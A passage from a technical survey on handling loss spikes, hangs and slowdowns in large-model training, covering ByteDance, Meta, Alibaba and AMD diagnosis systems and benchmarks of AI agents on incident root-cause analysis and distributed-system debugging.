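| Roll back | The spike is wide and an earlier checkpoint looks healthy | The spike returns |
| Roll back and skip data | Replays keep failing on the same batches | New spikes come later |
| Lower the learning rate | The run fails on many different batches | Slower learning |
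| Change the model | Gentler remedies have failed, or measurements point to one part of it | A temporary rise in loss, and new code in an expensive run |

A rollback is costly at scale. If 16,384 GPUs take 10 seconds per step, going back 1,000 steps discards

1,000 × 10 × 16,384 / 3,600 ≈ 45,500 GPU-hours.

Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, or $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the rollback costs about $91,000, plus the time needed to restart.

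Waiting can therefore save money. Suppose that the last good checkpoint is D steps back, that the loss has a probability p of recovering on its own, and that engineers would wait k more steps before giving up. Rolling back at once costs D steps. Waiting costs nothing if the loss recovers and D + k steps if it doesn't, so waiting is cheaper on average when

k < pD / (1 − p).

If a checkpoint is 250 steps back and the run has a 50% chance of recovering, engineers should wait up to 250 steps before intervening. If the chance is 10%, they should wait at most 27. Half of the first-phase spikes that remained in K2-Horizon's final run lasted four steps or fewer, so a spike that has already lasted 50 steps is unlikely to be harmless.

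The rule assumes that a spike leaves no damage once the loss recovers. *BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on a model of proteins and other biological data, compared validation results for checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful difference. These spikes had all passed within a few steps, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

Lowering the learning rate, as the OPT-175B team did, can make the final model worse. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a much lower rate prevented spikes in a chemistry model but left it with a higher final loss. Its developers also varied the precision, batch size and data order, and found that the spikes didn't depend on particular data. They stopped the spikes by moving the normalization layers and lowering β₂.

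Ling's developers skip data without rolling back, which uses less compute. When their software detects a spike, it skips that update and returns the data to later batches at random. If the data was harmless in itself, as PaLM's test suggests, the model can still learn from it.

### Why these decisions are hard to grade

The record of a run usually shows the result of only one choice, as with OPT-175B. To compare the choices, an examiner can start a branch for each one from the same checkpoint. Running five branches for 1,000 steps each would take about 228,000 GPU-hours in the example above.

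But each choice needs more than one branch. When K2-Horizon's team resumed from step 199,500 without changing anything, one of the six attempts that got far enough passed the danger point anyway, so a useless remedy would have seemed to work about one time in six. If the attempts are independent, three branches would all pass by luck only about one time in 200. Running three branches for each of the five choices takes 683,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

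The examiner also has to decide how long to run the branches. K2-Horizon's rollback to step 196,000 looked like a success at step 199,600 and less of one at step 200,520. Marin's rebuilt optimizer state looked good for a few thousand steps. The slow failures that Chen and colleagues studied might not appear until most of the budget has been used. A branch can also avoid spikes because it learns more slowly, so the examiner should compare validation loss after the same number of tokens as well as count spikes.

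Expert ratings are much cheaper, but experts disagree. According to Marin's report on the spikes, when the loss curve became public, some people told the team that the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said that things were probably fine. Both views had some basis. The run did become untrainable in its original form, but the team kept the weights from those 80,000 steps and built the final model on them. Experts could more reliably judge whether an agent had checked the validation loss, kept the old checkpoints and planned a test that could prove it wrong. Such a score would reward good habits but wouldn't show whether the decision was right.

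### Small models as substitutes

Forking takes little compute if the same instability appears in a small model. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* is the main evidence that this can happen. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues trained a range of small models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At high rates, attention scores grew and output logits drifted, two problems known from much larger models. The remedies that had worked in large models also worked in the small ones: normalizing the queries and keys, and adding a small penalty when the logits drift too far.

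In their experiments, every model whose largest attention score went above about 10,000 diverged. They plotted this score against model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model without normalizing the queries and keys, and it diverged as predicted.

The results cover only slow divergence, and the team states that it did not study the sudden spikes that often recover. Using a high learning rate in a small model is also an artificial way to produce a problem that a large model develops at a normal learning rate. Stability in a small model is weak evidence of stability in a larger one. Marin's 8-billion-parameter run did not need QK-Norm, and *Spike No More* reports more frequent spikes with 1.7 billion parameters than with 350 million. Router instabilities appear only in mixture-of-experts models.

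Chen and colleagues reproduced sudden spikes in small models, but the spikes largely disappeared when the normalization layers had adjustable scales, as they do in many current models. An examiner who used the version without adjustable scales could be grading agents on a problem that most large runs no longer have.

Small models can still be used to rank responses to a spike when the cause is the same as in the large run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that direct experiments on instability at full size are too expensive, and instead makes a small model unstable with an excessive learning rate. The original run's loss never returned to its previous trajectory, but a run restarted from the average of three earlier checkpoints got past the spike. An examiner could repeat such a comparison dozens of times for the cost of one branch of a full-size run.

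### Agents that adjust training runs

*Interactive Training* (2025) reports the most direct test of an agent. The researchers started a run with a learning rate of 0.005, which was far too high, and turned off the schedule that would have lowered it. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini read a summary of the recent losses and learning rates and chose to halve the rate, double it or leave it alone. It lowered the rate in time, and the run recovered. The test was easy because the learning rate was the only problem and the only setting the agent could change. A simple rule that halved the rate whenever the loss stopped falling might have done as well.

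*LLMZero* (2026) gives agents a broader task in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. One agent compares plots of the current run with those of the best earlier run, then decides whether to stop. Another proposes settings for the next run. The agents receive written descriptions of the metrics, including which combination of signals means training has collapsed. They can start again with new settings, whereas engineers in a large pretraining run try to save the current run.

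Routine decisions may not require a language model. *SOLAR* (2026) trains a small controller to set learning rates during pretraining. If the loss rises too far above its recent average, the system restores the last safe checkpoint.

Agents have become good at repairing damaged neural networks, which is a related skill. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gives them 42 deliberately damaged networks, with 25 minutes and 50 forward passes for each. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while the next best model, GPT-6.2 Sol, recovered 49%. An agent that can find a fault inside a network could probably help diagnose an unstable run. But each network in the test has a known healthy version to compare with, and the agent doesn't have to weigh a repair against the cost of keeping thousands of GPUs waiting.

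None of these four tests requires an agent to choose between waiting, rolling back and changing the model in a large run. OpenAI has measured how well its agents monitor its own training runs, but that is a broader task. K2-Horizon's record could be used to write a harder test question. The team set no limit on how often its software can resume from the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. An examiner could give an agent the logs after the third failed attempt at step 199,500 and ask how far to go back. The record already contains the results of two possible answers, trying the same checkpoint again and going back 3,500 steps.

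## How hangs and slowdowns are diagnosed at ByteDance, Meta and AMD

A run can hang or slow down without any change in the loss. In a hang, the job stops making progress but doesn't exit. In a slowdown, it trains correctly but at a lower speed, often because one slow GPU or node, called a straggler, holds back the others. Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 hangs at ByteDance in three months, about a tenth of all incidents. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 127 errors and 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. Of the slowdowns, 57 were sudden and 78 came from changes to code or settings. A slowdown caused by new code is harder to notice, because the job is slow from its first step and nobody knows exactly how fast it should be.

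### Why one stuck rank stops the others

The ranks in a collective operation depend on one another's data. In one common form of all-gather, they are arranged in a ring and each passes pieces of data to the next. Deng and colleagues describe a ring of four in which rank 0 sends slowly. Rank 1 is late in the next step because it waits for rank 0, then rank 2 is late because it waits for rank 1, and eventually all four finish late together. The delay also spreads to other groups, because a GPU that sums gradients with the slow one may belong to a pipeline whose other stages need its output. At ByteDance, a stall can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

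PyTorch, the framework used for many of these runs, has a watchdog that aborts the job if a collective takes too long. A sample message in PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* gives the reporting rank, the type of operation (an all-reduce), its number in the sequence and the 10-minute time limit, but not the rank that failed to join the operation. Some jobs have limits of 30 or 60 minutes. Even a 10-minute wait on 9,600 GPUs wastes 1,600 GPU-hours.

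The original mistake can be in a different part of the program. Suppose one rank reads a damaged piece of data, catches the error and skips the rest of its step. It then joins one collective fewer than the others, and the job later stops at an all-reduce that is itself correct. The timeout also looks like a network fault, but often the network is not the cause. At Alibaba, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Aegis* that 71% of failures with errors spread over many machines were unrelated to the network.

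### Isolating machines at ByteDance

ByteDance handles most failures with ByteRobust, a system of fixed procedures that tries simple remedies first:

1. During training, it checks network cards, GPUs and operating systems every 2 to 30 seconds. If a GPU disappears, it stops the job and replaces the machine. For network problems it usually waits for a second alert, because links often recover.
2. If an error message points to a particular piece of code, it restores an earlier version.
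3. After a crash with no clear cause, it tests the GPUs, then the links inside each machine, then the links between neighbouring machines.
4. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job.
5. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes.
6. As a last resort, it runs a shortened model on small groups of machines, twice, with different groupings.

The last step groups the machines in two different ways and finds the machine that is in both faulty groups. With 24 machines numbered from 0, the first grouping puts consecutive machines together in fours, and the fault might appear in the group 12, 13, 14, 15. The second groups machines by the remainder when their number is divided by 6, and the fault might appear in the group 1, 7, 13, 19. Only machine 13 is in both. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, replacing machines after live checks resolved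 33% of failures, plain restarts 23% and code rollbacks 9%. Only 1% needed the double grouping.

Hangs need another method because they leave no error message. When network traffic has stopped for 10 minutes or the GPUs are barely computing, ByteRobust collects a stack trace, which lists the functions a program is currently running, from every training process. It groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. In one example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 had reached the gradient sum, 12 and 13 were waiting to receive data, 14 was trying to send data, and 15 was stuck in an all-gather. The last four formed one pipeline, so ByteRobust would replace all of them without identifying the broken one.

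In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline may cover eight machines, of which six or seven are healthy. Removing all eight takes away 64 GPUs, which wastes little compute compared with leaving 9,600 idle while engineers look for the exact fault. In one case ByteRobust removed six machines and training resumed. Stress tests took several days to establish that two of the six had defective GPUs.

In two production jobs, this method resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns without human help. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training, though Wan and colleagues had no matching run without ByteRobust for comparison. Diagnosis can also cause slowdowns. In one case, a GPU test tool removed a setting that fixed the clock speed, and the GPUs then ran too slowly.

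### Counting messages at Alibaba and ByteDance

A stack trace shows that a process is stuck in a collective but not how far the data has got. Alibaba and ByteDance therefore modified the communication library to keep counts. Alibaba's system is called Aegis and has no connection with the AEGIS that ByteDance uses against silent data corruption. Alibaba rents its GPUs to customers who don't want their training code changed, and it can replace the library without touching that code. ByteDance's system is Mycroft, which counts the chunks of data that a GPU has prepared, that its network card has sent, and that have arrived. The counts point to different faults:

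| Counts during a hang | Where to look |
|---|---|
| One GPU has started fewer collectives than the rest of its group | That GPU or its program, before the collective |
| More chunks prepared than sent | The network card, or a receiver that isn't ready |
| More chunks sent than delivered | The network, or a receiver that has failed |
| Every prepared chunk delivered, but the operation unfinished | The GPU that should prepare the next chunk |

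A straggler spends less time in a collective than the healthy GPUs, which have to wait for it, so the longest communication times point to the wrong GPUs. Aegis flags a GPU that spends less than 80% of the average time in the operation. Suppose that seven GPUs reach a collective after 100 milliseconds and an eighth after 160, and that the exchange then takes 20 milliseconds. The seven healthy GPUs spend 80 milliseconds in the collective and the slow one spends 20. The average is 72.5 milliseconds, so the limit is 58 and Aegis flags the eighth GPU.

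Alibaba reports that the time its GPUs sat idle waiting for a diagnosis fell by 71% in the month after it introduced the first version of Aegis. The second version, which included the counts, cut it by another 91%. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons from one in-house project whose job sizes were also changing.

Deng and colleagues tested Mycroft by injecting seven types of fault into a job on 32 GPUs, and it traced each one within 13 seconds. In production it detected 90% of stalls within 15 seconds and finished 60% of its analyses within 20 seconds. Over two months it ran 1,253 analyses and narrowed 705 of them to a single network flow. Nobody knows how many of these were right, because the true cause of a production failure is often hard to establish. Another system, described in *CCL-D* (2026), ran on 4,000 GPUs for a year and located the affected rank within six minutes.

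### Meta's graph of waiting ranks

Meta's fault finder collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the fault finder draws a graph of which collective is waiting for which. For example, a gradient sum may be waiting for a pipeline transfer, which is waiting for an all-reduce among eight GPUs. That all-reduce isn't waiting for another collective, so the fault finder draws a second graph of the eight GPUs. If seven have joined the all-reduce and are waiting for the eighth, the search ends at the eighth GPU. The whole analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 or more GPUs.

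Salpekar and colleagues tested the fault finder by deliberately causing about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs with hundreds of GPUs each. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 2.2%, or about 33 cases, it gave a short list that included the faulty server, mostly because it was hard to tell whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. This is the most reliable accuracy figure for any of these systems, because the team knew the right answer in every case. But each injected failure came from a particular server and caused a complete hang, so the figure doesn't cover slowdowns or bugs in code that runs on every server.

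### Meta's agent for communication timeouts

Once a team knows which rank stopped, it still has to find out why. Language-model agents have been doing this kind of work experimentally since at least 2024. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2024, *Enhancing Cluster Resilience*) built an agent that looked up past failures in about 250 records from GitHub and could run diagnostic tools. They demonstrated it on a simulated fault in which one GPU ran at a much lower clock speed. The agent found and fixed the fault within minutes, while they estimated that a senior engineer would need nearly an hour.

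Meta's newer agent works on watchdog timeouts, which caused 61 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs. The agent builds on PyTorch's Flight Recorder, which records each rank's recent collectives. An existing program lines up these records and lists the differences. *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes what the agent does next, using a made-up but typical case.

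A job times out during the backward pass. The agent first finds the last collective that each rank reached, then sorts the ranks into groups:

| Group | Last known position |
|---|---|
| A, most ranks | Waiting at all-reduce number 812 |
| B, a few ranks | Still at number 811 |
| C, one rank | No recent collectives; its CPU is in a different part of the step |

The numbers count collectives, and each training step contains many. Rank C may be stuck on its CPU, or it may have taken a different path through the program. In this example the evidence points to a different path, so the agent works backwards to the earliest point where the ranks diverge. They all follow the same path up to one training step, but in the next, C returns early and never reaches the gradient sum.

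The agent then matches the stack traces to the source code and reads the function that runs each step. It finds a condition that can be true on one rank and false on another, such as a rule to stop early or a handler that catches an error locally. The fix is to make all ranks decide together. Each rank can contribute 1 if it has met its condition for stopping and 0 if it hasn't, and an all-reduce gives every rank the same total. If the total is above zero, they all stop. The agent also suggests two or three checks at that point in the code, so that any future mismatch between ranks causes an immediate, clear error. An engineer confirms the diagnosis and makes the change.

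Liu and colleagues state that almost all watchdog timeouts come from ranks issuing mismatched collectives. By contrast, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 26 hangs in one month, of which 21 came from infrastructure and only five from user code. The companies may be sorting their failures differently, since Meta lists timeouts separately from identified hardware faults. The share of hangs that come from user code affects how useful the agent is, because reading code helps little when a GPU has broken.

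### AMD's agent

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes using an ordinary coding agent, either Cursor or Claude Code, to diagnose failures. The agent can read job logs and source code, and query a database that puts measurements from the GPUs, servers, network and training program on one timeline. AMD's engineers wrote three runbooks for it, which they call skills. One is for classifying a failed job, one for profiling the GPUs' work and one for searching the measurements. Each sets out which queries to run, how to read the results and what to try next. The agent has no access to the job scheduler, so it can't cancel somebody's run by mistake.

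The clearest case is a 24-node job with 192 GPUs that slowed down without any error. A user asked the agent why the throughput was so bad. The agent found that each GPU had processed about 3,293 tokens per second until step 96, then 2,620, then 3,288 again for 34 steps, and finally 2,520. It compared these changes with the network measurements and found that twenty nodes had never resent a packet, while bursts of resending on the others matched the changes in speed. The agent recommended leaving out four nodes. The user started a new job without them, and it ran at 3,287 tokens per GPU per second, 30% faster than the earlier job's final 2,520.

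The user removed the four nodes together, so the new job confirms that the problem lay among them but not that all four were faulty. Fixed rules could probably also have found them. Aegis, for example, flags a server whose reading stays more than two standard deviations above the average for ten minutes. If 20 servers resend nothing and four resend at the same rate, that limit is 91% of the four servers' rate, so the rule catches all four. If five of the 24 servers resent at the same rate, the limit would be higher than that rate and the rule would catch none.

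In another case, a 24-node job stopped at step 71, and the coordination software reported that tasks 8 and 10 had crashed. The agent noticed that task 8 had finished step 71 and then logged the report of its own crash, which a crashed process can't do. The coordination software declares a task dead after 900 seconds without a signal, so the agent looked at the 15 minutes before the stop. The GPUs of both tasks had drawn about 900 watts throughout, the same as those of task 9, and the network showed almost no errors, so the tasks had been training normally. The cause was a flaw in the coordination software that let one long request block the signals a task sends to show it is alive. Without this check, an engineer might have replaced two healthy nodes and then had the same failure again.

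The third case needed the most investigation. Two 24-node jobs had identical settings, but the one started from a checkpoint was 1% slower, at 3,261 tokens per GPU per second against 3,295. GPU use, power, network errors and disk traffic were about the same. The agent found that the slower job had about 35 threads (strands of work that compete for the server's processors) ready to run on each server, against 18 in the other. The logs showed extra communication groups being set up while the checkpoint loaded. The agent traced these groups, in the checkpoint library's source code, to a broadcast of the weights that never closed its connections, so their threads kept running for the rest of the job.

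Two patches brought the speed back to 3,290. One closed the connections and the other removed unnecessary compilation that had also slowed training, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the slowdown the leaked threads caused. A 1% loss is easy to overlook, but in a run the size of Llama 3's it would come to about 212,000 GPU-hours.

Huang and Gu also describe a mixture-of-experts job that began to slow down around step 450. The agent found nothing wrong with the hardware, but it found that a penalty for uneven use of the experts had jumped at the same step. It concluded that the router had changed how it distributed tokens and that this had increased communication. The explanation is plausible but rests on timing alone, because nobody reran the job with a different penalty to test it.

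### How much the agent cases prove

Meta and AMD chose which cases to publish, and AMD's examples are all successes. Liu and colleagues say their approach has worked well but don't report how many timeouts the agent has handled or how often it was wrong. An abstract for an @Scale talk on the same work mentions "strong early results", also without figures. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. It describes this result as preliminary, and engineers still have to confirm the cause.

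AMD's cases are also poor evidence of what its agent could do with an unfamiliar problem. Huang and Gu write that each prompt led to a useful result within minutes, but they later add that several cases were hard at first and became solvable only after repeated analysis and correction. Engineers then added the lessons to the runbooks, including a new procedure for throughput drops after the case of the four bad nodes and instructions for checking the thread count after the case of the leaked threads. An agent that solves the same case with the improved runbook is following steps that people have already worked out. AMD also warns that missing measurements can leave the agent without an answer, that two simultaneous faults can mislead it, and that people should verify its advice before acting on anything important.

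Scored tests are less encouraging, at least for older and smaller models. In *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the logs of 300 failed jobs. When the models attributed a failure to the infrastructure, they were correct 76–78% of the time. Today's agents are far more capable, but neither Meta nor AMD has published a comparable figure for them.

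### What agents add to fixed rules

Meta's fault finder locates a stuck machine in five seconds, so agents don't speed up that step. Five minutes of thought by an agent would waste 800 GPU-hours on a stalled job with 9,600 GPUs. For a hardware fault, it makes more sense to let fixed rules replace the machine and restart the job, and have the agent investigate afterwards. With a software bug, the restarted job may stop again at the same place. ByteRobust then goes back to older code, which gets training running but removes the new feature. An agent could save that feature by finding the faulty condition.

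Agents can also help when every machine has the same problem. Most of the fixed rules detect a machine that differs from its neighbours, but all 24 nodes in AMD's slow job had the extra threads. The agent found them by comparing two jobs and then reading the code of a library that no rule covered. Engineers can now write a rule for the thread count, and agents may be able to write some rules themselves. In *SIGMA* (2025), one agent proposes detection rules as Python code, a second corrects the syntax and a third reviews the logic. The finished rules can then run without a language model.

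Much of this diagnostic skill can be tested on small machines. AMD's agent can read logs and query measurements without GPUs, and two ranks are enough to create a mismatch like the one in Meta's example. An examiner could plant hundreds of such bugs and count how many an agent finds.

Other faults disappear when the job gets smaller. Alibaba once had a failure in a 1,500-GPU job that its engineers could reproduce at full size. When they divided the machines into groups to narrow it down, every group worked, because they had arranged the groups to keep traffic away from the upper layers of the network, where the faulty switch was. The switch silently dropped packets larger than 1 kilobyte, so the routine network test, which sent only 64-byte packets, did not detect the fault. The engineers found the switch after they realised that the failure's absence from the smaller groups was a clue.

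## Tests of agents on cloud incidents and distributed-system bugs

Neither Meta nor AMD has published how often its diagnostic agent misdiagnoses training failures. Researchers have, however, scored agents on a related problem, diagnosing failures in ordinary online services. A bank's website or an online shop usually consists of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that send one another requests. When one fails, the programs that depend on it slow down or return errors, so the first alarm often comes from a program that isn't itself faulty.

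The engineer on call starts from the alarm and uses three kinds of telemetry to trace the failure to its source. Metrics are regular measurements such as CPU use, logs are the messages that programs write, and a trace records the path of one request through all the services that handle it. The task is to identify which component failed first, when it failed and why.

### OpenRCA

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this task into a test, *OpenRCA*. They took 1,753 failure records from the AIOps Challenge, a yearly contest in diagnosing such systems, and removed some records from the largest sets. Three engineers then removed cases where the telemetry was missing or didn't lead to the recorded cause. That left 335 failures in a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with over 68 GB of telemetry.

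A typical question gives a half-hour window, such as 9:00 to 9:30 on 20 March 2022, and asks which component of the market system failed and why. The agent chooses from a list of possible components and reasons. For the market, the correct answers include 44 components and 15 reasons, or 660 combinations, so guessing rarely works. An answer earns a point only if every requested part is right, with the time correct to within a minute.

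The telemetry is far too large for a model to read, so Xu and colleagues first gave models a sample with one value per minute. Even when engineers picked the 53 most useful of 1,263 metric types, Claude 3.5 solved only 5.4% of the cases. The team then built an agent in which one model plans the investigation and another writes and runs Python code on the raw data. With it, Claude 3.5 solved 11.3%, or 38 cases, the best result at the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with the agent, scoring 2.7% compared with 7.2% with the hand-picked metrics, according to the test's public leaderboard, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025).

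Scores have since more than tripled. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a score tracker, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, name RCAFlow as the strongest system published before theirs. RCAFlow solved 130 of the 335 cases (40.4% of the bank cases, 34.5% of the market cases and 47.1% of the telecom cases). But RCAFlow had a knowledge base of rules on how to handle faults in these systems. Without those rules, it solved 40 cases, about as many as Claude 3.5 had.

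Gopal and Krishnan tested how much such rules help. The market system runs as two deployments with the same layout. They had a model compare an agent's reasoning on the first deployment with the correct answers and write rules about which readings distinguish one fault from another. On the second deployment, these rules raised the score of an agent running GPT-5.2 from 11 to 28 of 78 cases. Rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics raised it to 15. A prescribed five-step procedure appeared to lower the agent's score, since it solved 22 cases without the procedure or the rules, although this difference could be due to chance.

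An agent on a training cluster would probably benefit from records of that cluster's past failures, much as AMD's agent benefits from its runbooks, but a new cluster has no such records. Results also vary from one system to another, and Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn engineers against picking a tool by its overall rank.

### ITBench and AIOpsLab

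AIOpsLab, a framework from 2025, runs live microservices, whereas OpenRCA uses recorded data. It generates traffic, injects a fault and lets the agent query the telemetry. The tasks range from detecting the fault to repairing it.

In IBM's ITBench, the agent works as a reliability engineer for services on Kubernetes, software that places programs on servers and restarts them when they fail. Other parts of the test cover security and cloud costs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis maintains a version with recorded incidents, the *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The agent has up to 100 turns to inspect alerts, events, traces and a map of the system. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true cause, and anything else it lists as a cause lowers the score. For example, if an incident has one true cause and the agent names both that cause and a symptom, it gets about half the credit.

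Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when this version appeared in May 2026, according to a post on Hugging Face. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 56.2%, Step 5 Preview 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.5%. Longer investigations don't necessarily give better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

The penalty for naming extra suspects is stricter than a training cluster needs for hardware faults. ByteDance, for example, removes healthy machines along with a broken one. The penalty makes more sense for software bugs, because engineers would have to check every suspect piece of code.

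### Why agents fail

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, point out that a success rate of, say, 14% on ITBench doesn't tell developers what to fix. They examined 310 runs for 14 known patterns of failure:

| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure patterns per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
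| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Recall is the share of true causes that the agent named. Naming extra causes doesn't lower it, so these figures are not comparable with Artificial Analysis' scores.

Gemini-3-Flash often found the right signals but stopped before checking its conclusion. Poor verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. In 92% of Kimi-K2's failures, the model planned one action and carried out another, and in about a quarter of them it abandoned the incident to debug its own scripts. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs. Repeating a step was mostly harmless and occurred in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs.

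Sebin and colleagues recommend against letting the agent decide when it has finished. Ordinary software should first require evidence, such as a cleared alert. The faster rerun of AMD's 24-node job was this kind of evidence.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, simplified the task to isolate the models' reasoning. They gave six open models ready-made alerts and information about how the system's parts depend on one another, with exactly one fault per case, and ran 48,000 diagnoses. On a system with 24 parts, the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included the right component and type of fault among its first three answers in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing. On OpenRCA's market system, it did so in 9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

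Letting the models investigate step by step rarely improved these scores. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, named the right component in its first three answers 31% of the time when it received everything at once, and 5% of the time with a workflow that made it plan first. Removing the traces often helped, because when the models had them, they focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as which server a program ran on.

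GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the runs with 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four had the clearest association with wrong answers:

- settling on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts

When the reasoning contained one of these flaws, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Hard cases may cause both the flawed reasoning and the wrong answer, so fixing the reasoning might help less than this figure suggests. The models tested were also small or old by late-2026 standards.

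Stronger models can reach the right diagnosis without enough evidence to support it. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. The researchers audited runs of this kind and found that only 5% had established the cause by another valid route. *DataTrace* (2026) mentions that OpenRCA 2.0, which also grades the steps of an investigation, similarly found that many correct answers lacked support. *Diviner* (2026) points out that a plausible but unsupported answer can delay a repair more than no answer at all.

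### Bugs in distributed systems

Once engineers know which component has failed, they may still have to find the mistake in its code. Meta's agent does this when ranks issue mismatched collectives. Two tests from 2026 measure the same skill on databases, message queues and other software that runs on several machines.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, collected 120 real bugs from 11 such systems. The agent receives the bug report, any logs that came with it and the code as it was before the fix, and has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. In 46% of cases there is more than one such block, and 63% of the reports have no usable stack trace. Results for five of the 13 models were:

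| Model | Correct files found | Correct blocks found | Named blocks that were correct | Bugs with unstable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 28% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 28% |

In cases without a stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the bug report named the faulty function, but 65.6% when it named no relevant code. A communication timeout in a training job is closer to the second case, because the message names the operation that stopped, not the code that caused the mismatch.

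Jiang and colleagues call the typical error "tunnel vision". In 98 of the 124 runs they could analyse, the agent's final answer lay within the first two source files it had opened. Small early choices could decide the result. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers, the successful runs found the decisive error by searching a log for the word "Exception". The failed runs opened the same log but read particular lines or searched for messages about electing a lead server, and missed the error.

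*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires agents to repair the bug, and checks each repair with a hidden test. It contains 60 bugs from 13 systems. The 31 hardest require reasoning about the state of several processes and the order of events. Given only a description of the symptom, ten models solved between 6.5% and 51.6% of these. Six of the models score within 7 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which consists mainly of bugs in single programs, but their scores span 42 points on the hardest part of DDBench.

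The team then repeated the test with short debugging notes, such as a stack trace or a list of suspicious function calls:

| Bugs | Average without notes | Average with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 that depend on several processes and their timing | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| 15 that involve the state of several processes | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| 14 that lie within one process | 67.9% | 77.1% |

On the hardest bugs, GPT 5.4's score rose from 41.9% to 67.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 51.6% to 64.5%. Both models are older than the leading ones in Jiang and colleagues' test, so current agents would probably do better. The gains suggest that good diagnostic tools could considerably help an agent on a training cluster, though the agent's own tools would also return a lot of irrelevant material.

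Accurate notes can still mislead an agent. In one case, the notes correctly showed that disk use had grown past 512 MB. Claude Opus 4.6 matched this figure to a default limit in the storage code and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading that code. The real fault was a thread stuck sending data to another server.

DDBench runs all the servers of a test system as processes in one container. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that most production failures could be reproduced with a few nodes. A few nodes are probably also enough to reproduce many logic errors in training code, but not problems like the slow start-up on Lablup's cluster.

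### A language-model service with injected faults

These tests reveal little about GPU faults. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) applied existing diagnosis methods, which were statistical programs rather than agents, to a service that answers questions with a language model. The service ran four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on its own A100, behind a gateway that distributed the requests.

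The researchers injected 120 faults into three of the four copies, one fault at a time. They overloaded the CPU, used up memory, delayed network traffic by a second or cut a GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts. Each method knew when the fault had begun and ranked six parts of the system as suspects. The table gives the share of faults for which the first suspect was correct:

| Method | Data | CPU | Memory | Network | GPU |
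|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | Metrics | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | Metrics | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | Metrics, logs and traces | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| TraceRCA | Traces | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MicroRank | Traces | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

NSigma is a simple method that ranks the parts of a system by how many standard deviations their metrics have moved from their earlier averages. It failed on the GPU fault because the standard GPU metrics hardly changed, even though the model answered more slowly. None of the 24 methods scored above 37% on this fault, and always blaming the same copy would have scored 33%. An agent with the same metrics would have had the same difficulty, so the remedy is to record more metrics, such as clock speeds and the time taken to produce each token.

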